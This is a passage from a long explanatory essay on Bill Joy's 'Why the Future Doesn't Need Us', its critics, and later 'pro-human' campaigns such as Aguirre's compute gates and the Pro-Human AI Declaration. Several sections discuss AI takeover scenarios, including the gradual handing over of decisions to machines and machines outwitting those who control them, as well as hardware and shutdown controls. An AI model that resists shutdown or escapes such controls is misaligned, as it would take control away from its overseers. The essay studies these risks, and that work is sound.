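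He then read Hans Moravec, a leading roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, who expected robots to succeed us. Moravec compared humans to the marsupials of South America, most of which died out within a few thousand years once northern mammals could walk across Panama. Robots could displace humans without hating them, because in a completely free market their industries would compete for matter, energy and space until humans could no longer afford to live. Moravec thought that governments could tax the robots and keep people in comfort, "perhaps for a long while", but Joy took him to mean that humans would eventually die out.

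Joy flew to Los Angeles to discuss all this with his friend Danny Hillis, a supercomputer designer. Hillis said the changes would come gradually and we would get used to them. Kurzweil had already quoted Hillis as saying, "if I can be 200 with a body of silicon, I'll take it." Both Hillis and Joy took the forecast seriously, but only Hillis liked it.

Joy got his picture of the future from transhumanist thinkers, but he took over their forecasts without their hopes.

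The passage that troubled Joy most was written by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber. Kurzweil quotes it at length in his book and names Kaczynski only on the next page. Kaczynski supposes that machines come to do everything better than people. People might then hand over one decision after another, because the machines decide better, until turning them off "would amount to suicide". This could happen without anyone choosing to surrender power or any machine seizing it. If people did keep control, a small elite would hold it and would no longer need anyone else's work. The elite might kill everybody else, let their numbers dwindle, or keep them fed and occupied like domestic animals.

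Joy used the passage much as Kurzweil had, naming Kaczynski as its author only after presenting the argument. He called Kaczynski's actions "murderous and, in my view, criminally insane". Kaczynski's bombs had killed three people and gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist, and Joy felt that he might easily have been the next target. Still, he saw "some merit in the reasoning" and thought that calling its author a Luddite didn't answer it. He was right about that, but delaying the attribution backfired. He told Reiss (2003), in the interview *Hope Is a Lousy Defense*, that he wished people reading the essay online could tell more easily when he was speaking and when he was quoting the Unabomber. He didn't need the passage for his main argument, which is about machines and organisms that copy themselves rather than dependence.

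### From self-replication to relinquishment

Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, an engineered microbe, a microscopic machine or a robot might make copies of itself, and the copies might make more. Joy knew about runaway copying from computer networks, where at worst it brings down the network, and he feared much greater damage in the physical world. He feared that genetic engineering could produce a man-made plague, and that nanotechnology, which manipulates matter on the scale of atoms and molecules, could produce what specialists called "gray goo". The nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler had described artificial bacteria so tough that they could spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust in days.

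Joy was just as worried about how little people would need to build these technologies. Nuclear weapons required rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons tended to require large-scale work. He expected the new technologies to need no large facilities or rare materials, so small groups or even individuals could misuse them. "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them," he wrote. This is why he wanted to limit knowledge as well as products. Knowledge is harder to control than a material such as uranium, because anyone can copy an idea once it is out.

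In 2000, Joy expected that by 2030 computers would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of the day, which seemed to make an intelligent robot possible by then. He thought a breakthrough in molecular "assemblers", tiny machines able to build almost any product, was quite likely within 20 years. On extinction, he cited the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk at 30 percent or more, and Kurzweil, who gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through". Both figures were personal judgements, but Joy's argument depends only on the weaker claim that the risk is too high to ignore.

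Joy's forecasts have held up much better for AI than for nanotechnology. Pethokoukis points out in *'Why the Future Doesn't Need Us,' a quarter century later* that Joy's nanomachines are still science fiction, while real nanotechnology has mostly produced things like waterproof fabrics and scratch-resistant coatings. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues in his early 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields could be one or two years away. Joy's 2030 now looks like a decent guess for machine intelligence, though not for self-replicating robots.

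Amodei also takes up Joy's point about small groups. He argues that people with the skill to start a plague rarely want to, and that an AI able to guide anyone through the work would remove this protection by helping disturbed loners who might want to start one. Amodei read Joy's essay when it came out and calls the issues it raises "surprisingly prescient", but he rejects giving up whole areas of technology.

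Joy considered two other ways of dealing with the danger. One was to spread into space before disaster struck. He asked who would take responsibility for those left behind, which would be most of us, and whether the emigrants would just take their problems with them. The other was to build shields. Drexler had proposed one made of nanomachines, a kind of immune system for the biosphere. Joy objected that it might attack the biosphere, as a person's immune system can attack the body. He thought shields against engineered organisms and robots would come too late, and that developing them would be at least as dangerous as the threats they were meant to stop. He concluded that relinquishment was "the only realistic alternative".

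Joy argues for relinquishment by ruling out the alternatives, but his argument is incomplete because he says little about intermediate options, such as safer designs and defences that stop most attacks but not all. He also judges the options by different standards. He rejects shields because they might fail or do harm, but he recommends relinquishment because it could help, even though it might fail too. He softened this contrast in his 2006 TED talk, *What I'm worried about, what I'm excited about*, where he asked for "sensible defense" alongside limits, since no limit will stop every determined individual.

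### Objections that a perfect shield would not answer

If someone built shields that made all three technologies safe, Joy's case for relinquishment would lose most of its force, but he would still have two objections to a posthuman future.

One of Joy's objections is to mind uploading, which he calls downloading. The near immortality that Kurzweil envisions depends on it. Joy asks what the chances are that we would afterwards "be ourselves or even human". He expects that life as a robot would have nothing recognisably human about it and that we could not regard such robots as our children, and he fears that "on this path our humanity may well be lost".

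Joy's question combines whether an upload would still be you with whether it would be human. The answers can differ, since an upload might be you without being human. Hillis seems to have seen it this way, because he was willing to give up his body but plainly expected to be around to enjoy the new one. Proving to him that the result wouldn't be human would not have changed his mind. Joy thought losing our humanity was bad in itself, and he gives hardly any argument about whether the person would survive.

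Joy gave Walker a fuller reason in *An Interview with Bill Joy*, published the same year. He called it "awfully arrogant" to think that we could design a post-biological world, and predicted that silicon life, once it began to evolve, "won't be human for long". This argument is better because it holds even if the first uploads are perfect copies. But it is about what their successors would become, so someone who only wanted to escape their own death could accept it and upload anyway.

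Joy's other objection is political. If we used genetic engineering to turn ourselves into "several separate and unequal species", he writes, we would threaten the idea of equality on which democracy rests. The problem would remain even if the new species were safe and happy, but a treatment that everybody received would not cause it. A defender of enhancement could reply that democracies already give equal votes to people of unequal talents. To answer this, Joy would have to show that bigger differences would break this arrangement. He doesn't, though bioconservatives have since argued the point at length.

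Joy's objection to living forever was milder. He took a list of four utopias from the French writer Jacques Attali: Eternity, Liberty, Equality and Fraternity. Kurzweil offered a technological route to Eternity, while Joy was drawn to Fraternity, in which people find happiness in the happiness of others. But he said only that near immortality "may not be the most desirable utopia" and that we shouldn't pursue it without considering the added risk of extinction. Someone who thought death essential to a good human life would have objected more strongly.

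Joy accepted much of what transhumanists want. He welcomed cures for disease and expected the new technologies to lengthen the average life. He thought golden rice, which scientists had engineered to contain vitamin A, was probably a good thing if its developers took proper care. He told Walker that we might extend our lives "substantially in our bodies as we know them" if we proceeded with extreme caution. Several healthy centuries would be enough to make someone posthuman by Bostrom's definition. Joy argued against merging with machines, splitting the species, and letting everyone develop whatever they like, but he did not oppose all improvements to the human body.

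### How relinquishment would work

Joy modelled his proposal on the abandonment of biological weapons. The United States had given them up on its own, without preconditions, because it realised that developing them took enormous effort but would arm its enemies, since rogue states and terrorists could easily copy them. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 turned this kind of restraint into treaties. Joy hoped that abolishing nuclear weapons would come next and that relinquishing dangerous technologies would become a habit.

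Countries would then have to check that nobody was cheating, which Joy thought difficult but not impossible. He said the difficulty depends on how hard it is to tell forbidden work from legitimate work. In 1945 governments could separate military from commercial nuclear work reasonably well, keep the military part in national laboratories, and detect tests by their radioactivity. Military and commercial work are harder to separate in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, which companies were developing for profit. Inspectors would need access to private firms and their computer systems. Joy expected strong resistance from people who valued their privacy and from companies with trade secrets, and he suggested new protections for intellectual property to make the inspections bearable.

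Joy also wanted scientists and engineers to adopt a code of conduct resembling the Hippocratic oath, and to blow the whistle when others broke it, even at high personal cost. Hans Bethe, one of the most senior surviving members of the Manhattan Project, had already called on all scientists to stop working on weapons of mass destruction.

Joy thought these burdens were lighter than the alternative. He told Salon (2000) that giving everybody all the information and then "letting any crazy person destroy things" was morally unacceptable.

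His precedent is weaker than he makes it sound. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors of its own, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for years after signing it. The conventions also target weapons, whereas Joy wanted to restrict research that might produce medicines as well. He never lists the research he would forbid, so his proposal could mean an end to self-replicating machines, to robots above a certain level of intelligence, or to most of AI. The physicist Anthony Aguirre has more recently called for closing the "gates" to AGI, which is a more specific target.

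Something like relinquishment may have happened once without a treaty. Pethokoukis suggests that fears such as Joy's may help explain why the US National Nanotechnology Initiative, which began in 2000, never pursued Drexler's assemblers. He thinks the world lost a great deal as a result. But the initiative may not have pursued them simply because they were too hard to build.

### Max More's reply

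Max More answered Joy within weeks in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He thought relinquishment was unworkable and "ethically appalling". About 25 years later, More argued with Yudkowsky about a ban on AI.

He argued that the proposal was unworkable because six billion people would never all agree to give up technologies that promised cures, wealth and military power. Governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, even though these are terrifying and relatively easy to detect. Compulsion would turn a "utopian fantasy" into a "frightening dystopia". Joy had conceded much of this when he wrote that verification would be on an unprecedented scale and would reduce people's privacy and freedom to some extent. But he gave no reason to expect agreement beyond our instinct for self-preservation and our "great capacity for caring". Transhumanists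 would also see dangers in a successful halt, since an overly broad, permanent one would be one of Bostrom's "crunches".

More had a stronger argument, which was that if careful countries stopped developing the technologies and hostile ones continued, the careful ones would have disarmed themselves. He wanted open societies to develop the technologies faster and put more effort into defence. His argument counts against Joy's favourite example, a country that gave up a weapon without waiting for anyone else. But the reasoning behind that country's decision also answers More. When a weapon is easy to copy, a responsible country that invents it first may help an irresponsible one get it.

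Whether Joy or More is right depends on whether new knowledge helps defenders more than attackers. Joy told Walker that in biology it does not, because an attacker needs only one virus to get through. More assumes that the side with the most advanced knowledge will be able to protect itself, but gives little evidence for this.

He also accused Joy of abandoning the sick and the ageing. According to Extropy Institute, Joy would stop progress in robotics and AI, which was "too bad" for people who were regaining their sight and hearing through implants. The accusation is unfair, because Joy proposed to limit only the technologies that are "too dangerous" and counted cures among the benefits. But Joy wouldn't say where the limit lay, so he couldn't promise that every cure would still be allowed.

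More added that humanity was already dying out one person at a time, in a "serial extinction" that we call ageing and death. To reject this argument, Joy must hold that losing everyone at once, with no one to come after them, is worse than losing the same people one after another. Many people believe that, though More's phrase makes it easy to forget.

More was careless with Joy's essay in places. He wrote that Kurzweil was talking to Moravec in the bar, but it was Searle. He also said that Joy never discusses Kurzweil's idea of gradually merging with machines, but Joy objects to that idea under the name of downloading. More was right to call Joy's remarks about losing our humanity "frustratingly offhand", but he left his own answer to them for another occasion.

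Near the end, More wrote that even if relinquishment did improve our chances of survival, he might not choose it, because he found "mere survival ethically and spiritually inadequate". No amount of evidence about safety would settle that objection. He suspected that he and Joy disagreed about basic values as well as facts. Joy also wanted more than survival, but he looked for it in compassion and fraternity, while More looked for it in overcoming human limits.

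### Kurzweil's "fine-grained" relinquishment

Kurzweil agreed with far more of the essay. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) wrote that he often defended Joy in public discussions against people who thought the dangers were impossible. He thought he and Joy differed over the "granularity" of relinquishment, meaning how large a piece of technology to give up. Kaczynski wanted to give up all technology. Kurzweil understood Joy to want to give up whole fields, such as nanotechnology, while he himself wanted to give up particular dangerous designs.

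Joy took his examples from nanotechnology. Drexler's Foresight Institute had proposed a guideline that engineers never build a physical device able to replicate in a natural environment. Another rule would ban replicators that carry their own copying instructions. In a design by the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle, each device would have to get those instructions from a secure central server, which could withhold them.

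Kurzweil rejected giving up nanotechnology as a whole because it came from thousands of engineers with different goals all making things smaller, so there was no single project to cancel. He argued that a ban would drive the work underground and leave the expertise to terrorists and other irresponsible people. He too quoted Kaczynski in support, citing his claim that we can't keep the good parts of technology, such as modern medicine, without the bad. Kurzweil accepted that claim but rejected Kaczynski's conclusion that we should get rid of both, arguing that we had to manage them instead.

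Kurzweil and Joy disagree less than Kurzweil suggests. Joy wrote of "certain kinds of knowledge" and of "certain" technologies within the three fields, and a ban on free-living replicators would fit that. But Joy would not have thought such rules sufficient. They would prevent accidents among engineers who followed them, but a terrorist would ignore them. Kurzweil recognised this and also proposed regulators, technological "immune" responses and police surveillance. He was somewhat reassured by computer viruses, whose harm he estimated at less than a thousandth of the benefit of computers and networks. But people can usually repair a computer after a bad infection, while Joy was worried about accidents that would leave nobody alive to repair the damage.

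The fine-grained approach is also weakest on AI. A central server can control how a simple machine copies itself, but it offers little protection against a machine that can outwit whoever runs the server. Kurzweil asked whether we could count on robots more intelligent than us to stay "reliably friendly to mere humans", but none of his examples of relinquishment addresses that question.

### Joy after the essay

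Five years later, the two men agreed that some knowledge should be relinquished. In *A recipe for destruction*, an opinion article in The New York Times, Kurzweil and Joy (2005) condemned the publication of the complete genetic sequence of a deadly flu virus. They thought scientists could publish the useful findings and share the full sequence only under suitable security. They called for international agreements to limit such publications and for a huge programme to develop defences. The proposal restricted knowledge, as Joy wanted, but very narrowly, as Kurzweil preferred.

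Joy had trouble turning his warning into a plan of action. "I stand by everything I wrote," he told Reiss in 2003, but he had written two book manuscripts and published neither. The first was a wake-up call, which he thought people no longer needed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The second proposed remedies, but they didn't satisfy him. By then he was saying that scientists should police themselves, with an oath and some leadership from international organisations, and that he was not asking governments to do it. However, the inspections he described in 2000 would probably have needed governments to run them.

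By 2006 Joy had given up the book and become a venture capitalist. In his TED talk, he described a $200 million fund for defence against pandemics and biological attack, and another $100 million for environmental technologies, where he had high hopes for new materials such as carbon nanotubes. Given his enthusiasm for a product of nanotechnology, he is unlikely to have wanted to abandon the field altogether by then. Either he had always meant to give up only part of it, or he had changed his mind.

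He still denied that more technology could solve a problem in how we manage technology. He wanted to limit access to some information and have companies insure themselves against the catastrophes they might cause, so that an actuary would decide whether a risky product was affordable. According to a note in his own essay, a similar idea, legal liability, would fail because no developer could ever cover the cost of destroying the biosphere. Insurance might therefore work for a dangerous drug but not for the disasters that had frightened him.

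Joy had come to think those disasters less likely, or at least he spoke of them more calmly. When Huang (2006) asked him in *How much do we need to know?* whether humanity would survive the next hundred years, Joy said he did not believe we would become extinct this century, "though we could make a pretty big mess". By then he was talking mainly about pandemics and terrorism. He did not return to uploading or the danger of unequal human species in that interview or the one with Reiss.

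Joy has since given a talk in Berkeley on computing from 1975 to 2025. The organisers' announcement, CSGE's *50 Years of Advancements*, mentions his Wired essay and says the talk will include some thoughts on managing technology and on the future of AI computing. It also describes him as an investor in Nodra.AI and an unpaid adviser to it. Joy has evidently not given up AI himself, though he could invest in one AI company and still want the world to forgo the most dangerous kinds of AI.

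## What do campaigns to keep the future human reject?

Campaigners who call for a "human future", or describe themselves as "pro-human", reject AI that would take control of the world away from people. They have no shared position on whether people should become posthuman. The physicist Anthony Aguirre wants no one to build AGI for now, but he welcomes much longer lives. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel rejects most posthuman futures outright. The Pro-Human AI Declaration, which more than 900 people have signed, criticizes "altering" humanity in one sentence but includes no rule against it.

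### Closing the gates to AGI

Unlike Joy, Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, spells out what he would forbid. Aguirre leads the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. He takes AGI to stand for "Autonomous-General-Intelligence", which combines autonomy (acting independently), generality (the breadth of tasks a system can handle) and intelligence (how well it performs them).

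At present only humans combine high levels of all three properties. AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of Go, is useless at anything else. A system that answers questions on every subject is general, but it leaves the decisions to the person asking. Aguirre thinks the combination makes people so effective, and that a machine with all three properties could replace a worker completely. Enough such machines could replace people in running civilisation.

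The "gates" are the limits that would keep such systems from being built. Aguirre wants governments to:

- measure and report the computing power that companies use for AI
- cap the amount that anyone may use to train or run a system
- make developers strictly liable for harm done by systems that combine all three properties, with lighter rules for narrower ones
- demand proof of safety and controllability before anyone builds the most capable systems.

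He thinks governments could enforce the caps because advanced AI needs huge numbers of specialised chips, and very few companies can make them. One firm, ASML, makes the machines that etch them. Manufacturers could also build controls into the chips. A chip might stop working unless a regulator kept renewing its licence, or a nearby station might check its location by sending it a message and timing the signed reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick enough reply proves that the chip is close by.

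Hardware is easier to police than the knowledge Joy wanted to limit, though perhaps only for a while. Aguirre admits that as chips get faster, the caps will apply to ever smaller groups of them, and that better algorithms could require lower caps or make them irrelevant.

Aguirre wants companies to build "tool AI" instead, which can be very powerful as long as it lacks the full combination. He argues that we don't need an artificial nuclear physicist to do better nuclear physics, because we already have human physicists who would benefit from better tools. People would make the important decisions. If a tool acted by itself, its makers would have to guarantee limits on what it could do, ideally with a mathematical proof that, for example, a human can always shut it down.

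Solving alignment would not change Aguirre's mind. He compares a person in charge of a superintelligence to a fern in charge of General Motors. Even if the bylaws required the company to do what the fern wants, the fern could not follow what the company was doing, let alone direct it. A superintelligence might treat us well, but "the future would belong to it, not us". Soares, by contrast, thinks a friendly superintelligence could do far better with the future than unenhanced humans. Aguirre sees a loss even in a world where nobody dies and everyone is comfortable, because people would no longer be running it.

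### Cures, upgrades and uploads

None of this settles what Aguirre thinks about people who want to change themselves. He addresses that most clearly in a list of what he believes people pursuing superintelligence really want.

| Aims | Aguirre's judgement |
|---|---|
| Cures for many or all diseases; stopping and reversing ageing; new sustainable energy | Largely "single-edge", so probably very good |
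| Human upgrades or designer organisms; nanotechnology; mind uploads; exotic physics or space technologies | "Double-edged", with huge possible benefits and immense risks |
| Superhuman advice; superhuman planning | A polite name for AI telling people what to do |
| Power | What much of the race is really about |

A bioconservative such as Kass would have objected to reversing ageing, one of the central hopes of transhumanism. Aguirre groups reversing ageing with curing disease and says it is hard to argue against letting people live longer if they choose.

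He worries about upgrades and uploads, as he does about nanotechnology and new physics, because any of them would be very hard for us to manage if it appeared tomorrow. Unlike Joy, he doesn't say that an upload would no longer be human, nor does he call enhancement degrading. His objection would weaken if the technology arrived slowly enough for society to prepare.

One passage offers limited evidence that Aguirre opposes human enhancement. He argues that humanity can limit AI because it has already limited other things, among them nuclear technologies, space weapons, "the bioengineering of humans, and eugenics". He adds that no army has bred cloned or genetically engineered supersoldiers, although this is probably possible. He plainly approves of at least some of these limits, but he uses them mainly to show that people can decline to build something, and they are of very different kinds.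 Governments regulate nuclear technology without forbidding it. Most transhumanists also oppose eugenics when that means the state deciding who may have children, so approving of that limit tells us little about voluntary enhancement.

Aguirre also leaves open the possibility of building AGI later. In the chapter *Engineering the future* of *Keep the Future Human*, he describes the choice as not supplanting humanity with machines, "at least for a while". He concedes that without AGI it will take longer to reach immortality and cure all diseases, and calls this "a real cost". Still, he thinks we can wait until AGI is safe and that almost everyone will then enjoy the benefits. This is true if "everyone" includes future people, but those who die in the meantime will miss the benefits, and they are the people whose interests Bostrom counted when he argued for short delays.

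In *The choice before us*, the closing chapter of Keep the Future Human, Aguirre rejects building a "successor species". But he adds that if humanity decides to go beyond tool AI, with strong safety guarantees and after a global discussion, "that option continues to be ours to pursue". Elsewhere he imagines that we might one day choose to create AI systems more like "wise and powerful benefactors" than tools.

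Aguirre therefore wants to postpone AGI and leave the decision about it to humanity as a whole. He is wary of some posthuman technologies and enthusiastic about others, so he isn't an anti-transhumanist. He and Soares could support the same halt today and even agree on when to end it. They would disagree if humanity permanently rejected a safe superintelligence, which Soares would call a catastrophe and Aguirre would accept as our choice.

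### Hoel's Shakespeare test

Hoel wants the future to stay human for its own sake. He is a longtermist, but in his 2022 essay *How to prevent the coming inhuman future*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, he argues that most longtermists have missed an obvious goal, "making sure that humanity remains human". He would put this goal alongside preventing extinction.

Hoel gives two reasons. The first is that our ethics applies only to beings reasonably like us. Murder is wrong among humans, but Hoel doubts that the word means anything for a digital mind that can copy itself endlessly. The further a civilisation departs from us, the less we can say about whether it is going well. His second reason is that being human is valuable in itself, apart from happiness. The people in *Brave New World* are drugged and content, but we still pity them because they have lost human relationships.

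Hoel proposes a "Shakespeare Test" for deciding whether a future is human enough. The test is whether a civilisation still contains things that Shakespeare wrote about, and whether its members could still appreciate his plays. Hoel would call it a horror if lovers, rivals, parents and children had changed so much that Shakespeare had nothing to say about them.

He then describes three futures that he thinks would fail. In the first, parents design their children's genes. Hoel's argument begins with a rule from evolutionary biology. A gene for helping relatives can spread if

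*rb* > *c*,

where *r* is how closely related the helper is to those helped, *b* is the benefit to them, and *c* is the cost to the helper. Some biologists add the benefit to the whole group, *B*, because groups of altruists can outcompete groups of selfish individuals. The condition then becomes

*rb* + *B* > *c*.

Parents who choose genes have little reason to care about *B*, because it goes mostly to strangers while their own child bears the disadvantage. So they will tend to pick intelligence over empathy and athleticism over bravery. Hoel predicts that if enough parents do this, the result will be brilliant and beautiful people with contempt for everybody else.

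This is a good argument against leaving genetic design to a market, and it is more precise than Joy's fear of unequal species. But many parents want kind children, partly because they live with them. A government could also permit some changes and forbid others. Hoel would allow gene editing to fix genetic diseases.

In the second future, machines that have no conscious experience take over much of life. Hoel relies on Searle's thought experiment of a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following rules in books, without understanding a word. Fewer than 18% of the philosophers in a 2020 survey thought that the room would understand Chinese. If something can be intelligent without being conscious, a world of superintelligent machines might have nobody in it to enjoy anything. Soares has a very similar fear, although he hopes for conscious artificial minds and Hoel calls the unconscious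 kind "abominations". Hoel also doubts whether uploaded brains would be conscious. That gives people who want to be uploaded a practical reason to hesitate, since an upload might behave exactly like them and feel nothing. But the argument shows only that uploads may be unconscious, so someone who became confident that uploads are conscious would need another reason to refuse.

In the third future, human brains are joined together, which Hoel thinks might eventually result from Musk's work on brain implants. He cites patients who behaved in some ways like two people after surgeons cut the main connection between the two halves of their brains. He argues that if cutting a connection can turn one stream of consciousness into two, adding connections between people might turn many into one. Billions of separate lives could end that way without anyone dying in the usual sense.

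Hoel's test allows for large changes to the body. He says that people who lived healthily into their hundreds, or had abolished disease and even death, could still find Shakespeare relevant. *A Midsummer Night's Dream*, for example, is full of immortals. Such people would be posthuman by Bostrom's definition, but Hoel's objection is to changes in how people think and relate to each other.

Even there, some posthumans might pass. Adults can enjoy a children's story while understanding more than a child does, and a being with new senses and a much larger mind might enjoy *Hamlet* in the same way. The test is better at detecting minds that have lost something human than minds that have added to it. Hoel's first reason is also in tension with his conclusion, because if we can't judge an inhuman civilisation, we can't say it is horrible. He needs the claim that humanness is valuable in itself,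 and he gives little argument for it to readers who don't already find it intuitive.

Hoel gives enormous weight to the far future and wants it full of "humans forever", which makes him a counterexample to the idea that longtermism leads to posthumanism.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

Aguirre's institute has since helped to build a coalition around the demand for a human future. Hardin (2026) describes in *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* how faith groups, conservative broadcasters, unions, progressive organisations and AI researchers wrote a joint text in a series of workshops and ratified it in New Orleans. The Future of Life Institute's original copy of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) is dated 26–28 January, and the coalition announced the declaration on 4 March.

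*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) consists of a preamble and 33 principles in five parts:

- Keeping humans in charge: people must be able to override AI systems and switch them off, and nobody may build systems that copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously or resist shutdown.
- Avoiding concentration of power: there should be no AI monopolies or bailouts, and large changes to work and civic life need democratic support.
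- Protecting the human experience: companies must not exploit children's attachment to chatbots or let AI supplant family, friendship and faith communities.
- Human agency and liberty: people should control their personal data, and AI systems must not become legal persons.
- Responsibility and accountability for AI companies: developers are liable for defects, and some executives could face criminal penalties.

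None of the 33 principles mentions gene editing, brain implants, longer lives or uploading. The preamble describes a "race to replace" people as creators, carers, workers and decision-makers, then makes the only direct reference to changing humanity: "An influential fringe even advocates altering or replacing humanity itself." The coalition then rejects this path.

The sentence combines two different wishes. Successionists want to replace humanity, but "altering" it could cover anything from a safer version of today's gene therapy to turning everybody into software, and the drafters don't say which they mean. A bioconservative can read the word as a condemnation of enhancement. A transhumanist could reply that the preamble is about AI companies pushing people aside, which an adult who chooses a longer life isn't doing. The text supports the bioconservative reading slightly better, because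 it lists altering humanity as an extreme case of what the coalition opposes, though it proposes nothing to prevent such alteration.

The principle on personhood is a more serious obstacle for posthumanists. It forbids giving AI systems legal personhood and says engineers should not design them "such that they deserve personhood". If engineers followed this principle permanently, they would never build the digital people Soares hopes for. The principle might also affect uploading, depending on whether a court would regard an uploaded mind as a human on new hardware or as an AI system with a human's memories. The principle does not settle that question.

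The Declaration is less strict about superintelligence than about AI personhood. It calls on governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it "can be done safely and controllably", along with strong public support. Like Aguirre's gates, this ban has conditions for ending it, while the rule on personhood has none. A reader could therefore take the Declaration to allow an obedient superintelligence one day, but never a machine with rights.

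The conditions come from a one-sentence statement that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, which calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until almost the same two conditions are met. Its first signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the former Irish president Mary Robinson and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. The statement doesn't mention enhancement, altering humanity or the status of machines. Someone who wanted to become posthuman, but feared that superintelligence would kill everyone first, could therefore sign it without reservation. To sign the Declaration, the same person would have to accept a sentence or two they disagreed with.

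### What the organisers asked voters

The institute also commissioned a survey on whether Americans agreed with the principles. According to the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), pollsters questioned 1,004 likely voters online on 19 and 20 February. They weighted the answers by gender, race, education, age and vote in the 2024 presidential election, and the margin of error was 4.7 percentage points.

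Eighty percent of respondents preferred keeping humans in charge, while 10% preferred fast and lightly regulated development. Majorities of both Kamala Harris's voters (89%) and Donald Trump's (73%) chose the first option. On superintelligence, 69% agreed with the conditional prohibition and 9% disagreed.

The gaps are far too large for sampling error to explain, but the wording contributed to them. The description of the first option combined human control with protection for children, privacy, strong relationships and accountable companies. The second offered fast progress, few rules and trust in the market. Someone who wanted a brain implant and a 300-year life would still have had good reason to choose the first option if they also wanted safer chatbots for their children.

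The questions about single principles are more informative, and they also drew large majorities for off-switches (83%) and for human authority to override AI (85%). The poll is good evidence that American voters want people to control AI, but not that they want people to stay as they are. The institute's published findings include no question about enhancement, longer lives, uploading or the "fringe" that wants to alter humanity, and no figure for AI personhood.

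### Humanism from a company building superintelligence

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, is one of four signatories named at the top of the Declaration. He also leads a team that aims to build superintelligence. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman 2025) announced the team and explained how he reconciles this work with the Declaration. He wants AI that is "subordinate" and "controllable", has limited autonomy, and concentrates on particular fields such as medicine or energy.

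Suleyman's leading example is a diagnostic system that solved 85% of the difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while human doctors solved about 20%. Aguirre would probably class this as tool AI, since it is extremely capable but narrow. Suleyman also promises everyone an AI companion that will help them learn, act and get things done. This fits the category less well because it sounds much more general.

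He writes that no developer or safety researcher he has met has a reassuring answer to how we could guarantee control over a system that keeps getting smarter than us. This makes him an AI-risk thinker, although Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief*, reports that he dismissed an estimate of more than 10% for the chance that AI wipes out humanity as "not really a helpful frame". In the same interview he called on AI companies to tell responsible outsiders how capable their models are, and Microsoft published a code of conduct for its "humanist" models that day.

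Keeping Suleyman's promise to put people first would require Microsoft to give something up. Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, reports that the company would put human control ahead of maximum capability. But Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) took the announcement as a sign that Microsoft intended to catch up in the race to build AGI. Suleyman writes that he rejects talk of such a race.

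He can sign a call to prohibit superintelligence and build something he calls superintelligence without contradicting himself if he means separate systems that each excel in one field, rather than superintelligence in the usual sense. The Declaration doesn't define the word. If his team's systems become general, his work will conflict with the call he signed unless scientists and the public have approved superintelligence by then.

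Suleyman's humanism is about keeping machines below humans. He wants humanity to remain "at the top of the food chain" and writes that humans matter more than AI. He writes nothing about changing humans, though he celebrates technology for raising life expectancy from 30 to 75. *A warning about 'model welfare'* (Suleyman, 2026) argues that AI systems are not conscious and must stay that way, partly because a machine that believed it had rights would be much harder to control. This argument closely fits the Declaration's principle on personhood.

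Less than two months later, Suleyman said he would consider giving AI systems rights if he saw evidence that they were conscious (Landymore, 2026, *Microsoft AI CEO Says He's Open to Agents Deserving Rights*). That need not contradict his signing the Declaration, because the law can protect a being without making it a legal person, as it does with animals. But he apparently would make an exception for AI systems that show evidence of consciousness, which the Declaration does not.

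### What a signature commits people to

By 5 December 2026, 908 people and 313 organisations had signed the Declaration. Their views on enhancement are sometimes directly opposed.

Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, which promotes marriage and family life, welcomed it and accused Silicon Valley and the federal government of being "engaged in a transhumanist project to supplant the human person and our families". Joe Allen of the populist group Humans First, who has written a book against transhumanism, also signed. So did *The New Atlantis*, a journal whose first issue carried an essay by Kass against using biotechnology to pursue perfection.

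London Futurists, a discussion group, is on the same list. Its chair, David Wood, is a transhumanist who co-wrote a book on defeating death. Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also signed. Yudkowsky co-founded that institute and Soares is its president. Bourgon may or may not share their hope for a posthuman future, but he works with them and still signed a text criticizing people who want to alter humanity.

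Some organisations said they endorsed a general direction. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, supports the "spirit" of the principles and added its own statement about work. Project Liberty Institute signed in support of the Declaration's "animating vision" and said that some of its provisions on liability and competition needed elaboration. Members of the public can commit to even less. The campaign group Ekō is trying to collect a million signatures on *Pro Human Declaration*, where the pledge names only the five headings.

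A signature is therefore good evidence that someone wants humans to control AI, and fairly good evidence that they would halt superintelligence for now. Learning what they think about enhancement requires reading their other work. Toscano and Wood both signed a "pro-human" declaration, but Toscano sees transhumanism as part of what he is fighting, while Wood hopes humans will live far longer than they ever have.

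## Why do churches and religious thinkers object to both advanced AI and enhancement?

The Catholic Church objects to both because it thinks they rest on a mistaken view of the human being as a set of abilities that engineers could copy into a machine or increase without limit. The Church teaches that a person is body and soul together, and has the same worth whatever their abilities. It still accepts much of AI and medicine, and it worries more about what people will do to one another with machines than about machines escaping control. Many evangelical Protestants take a similar view of human worth, but some Christians and Mormons believe the same doctrines give them a duty to enhance humanity.

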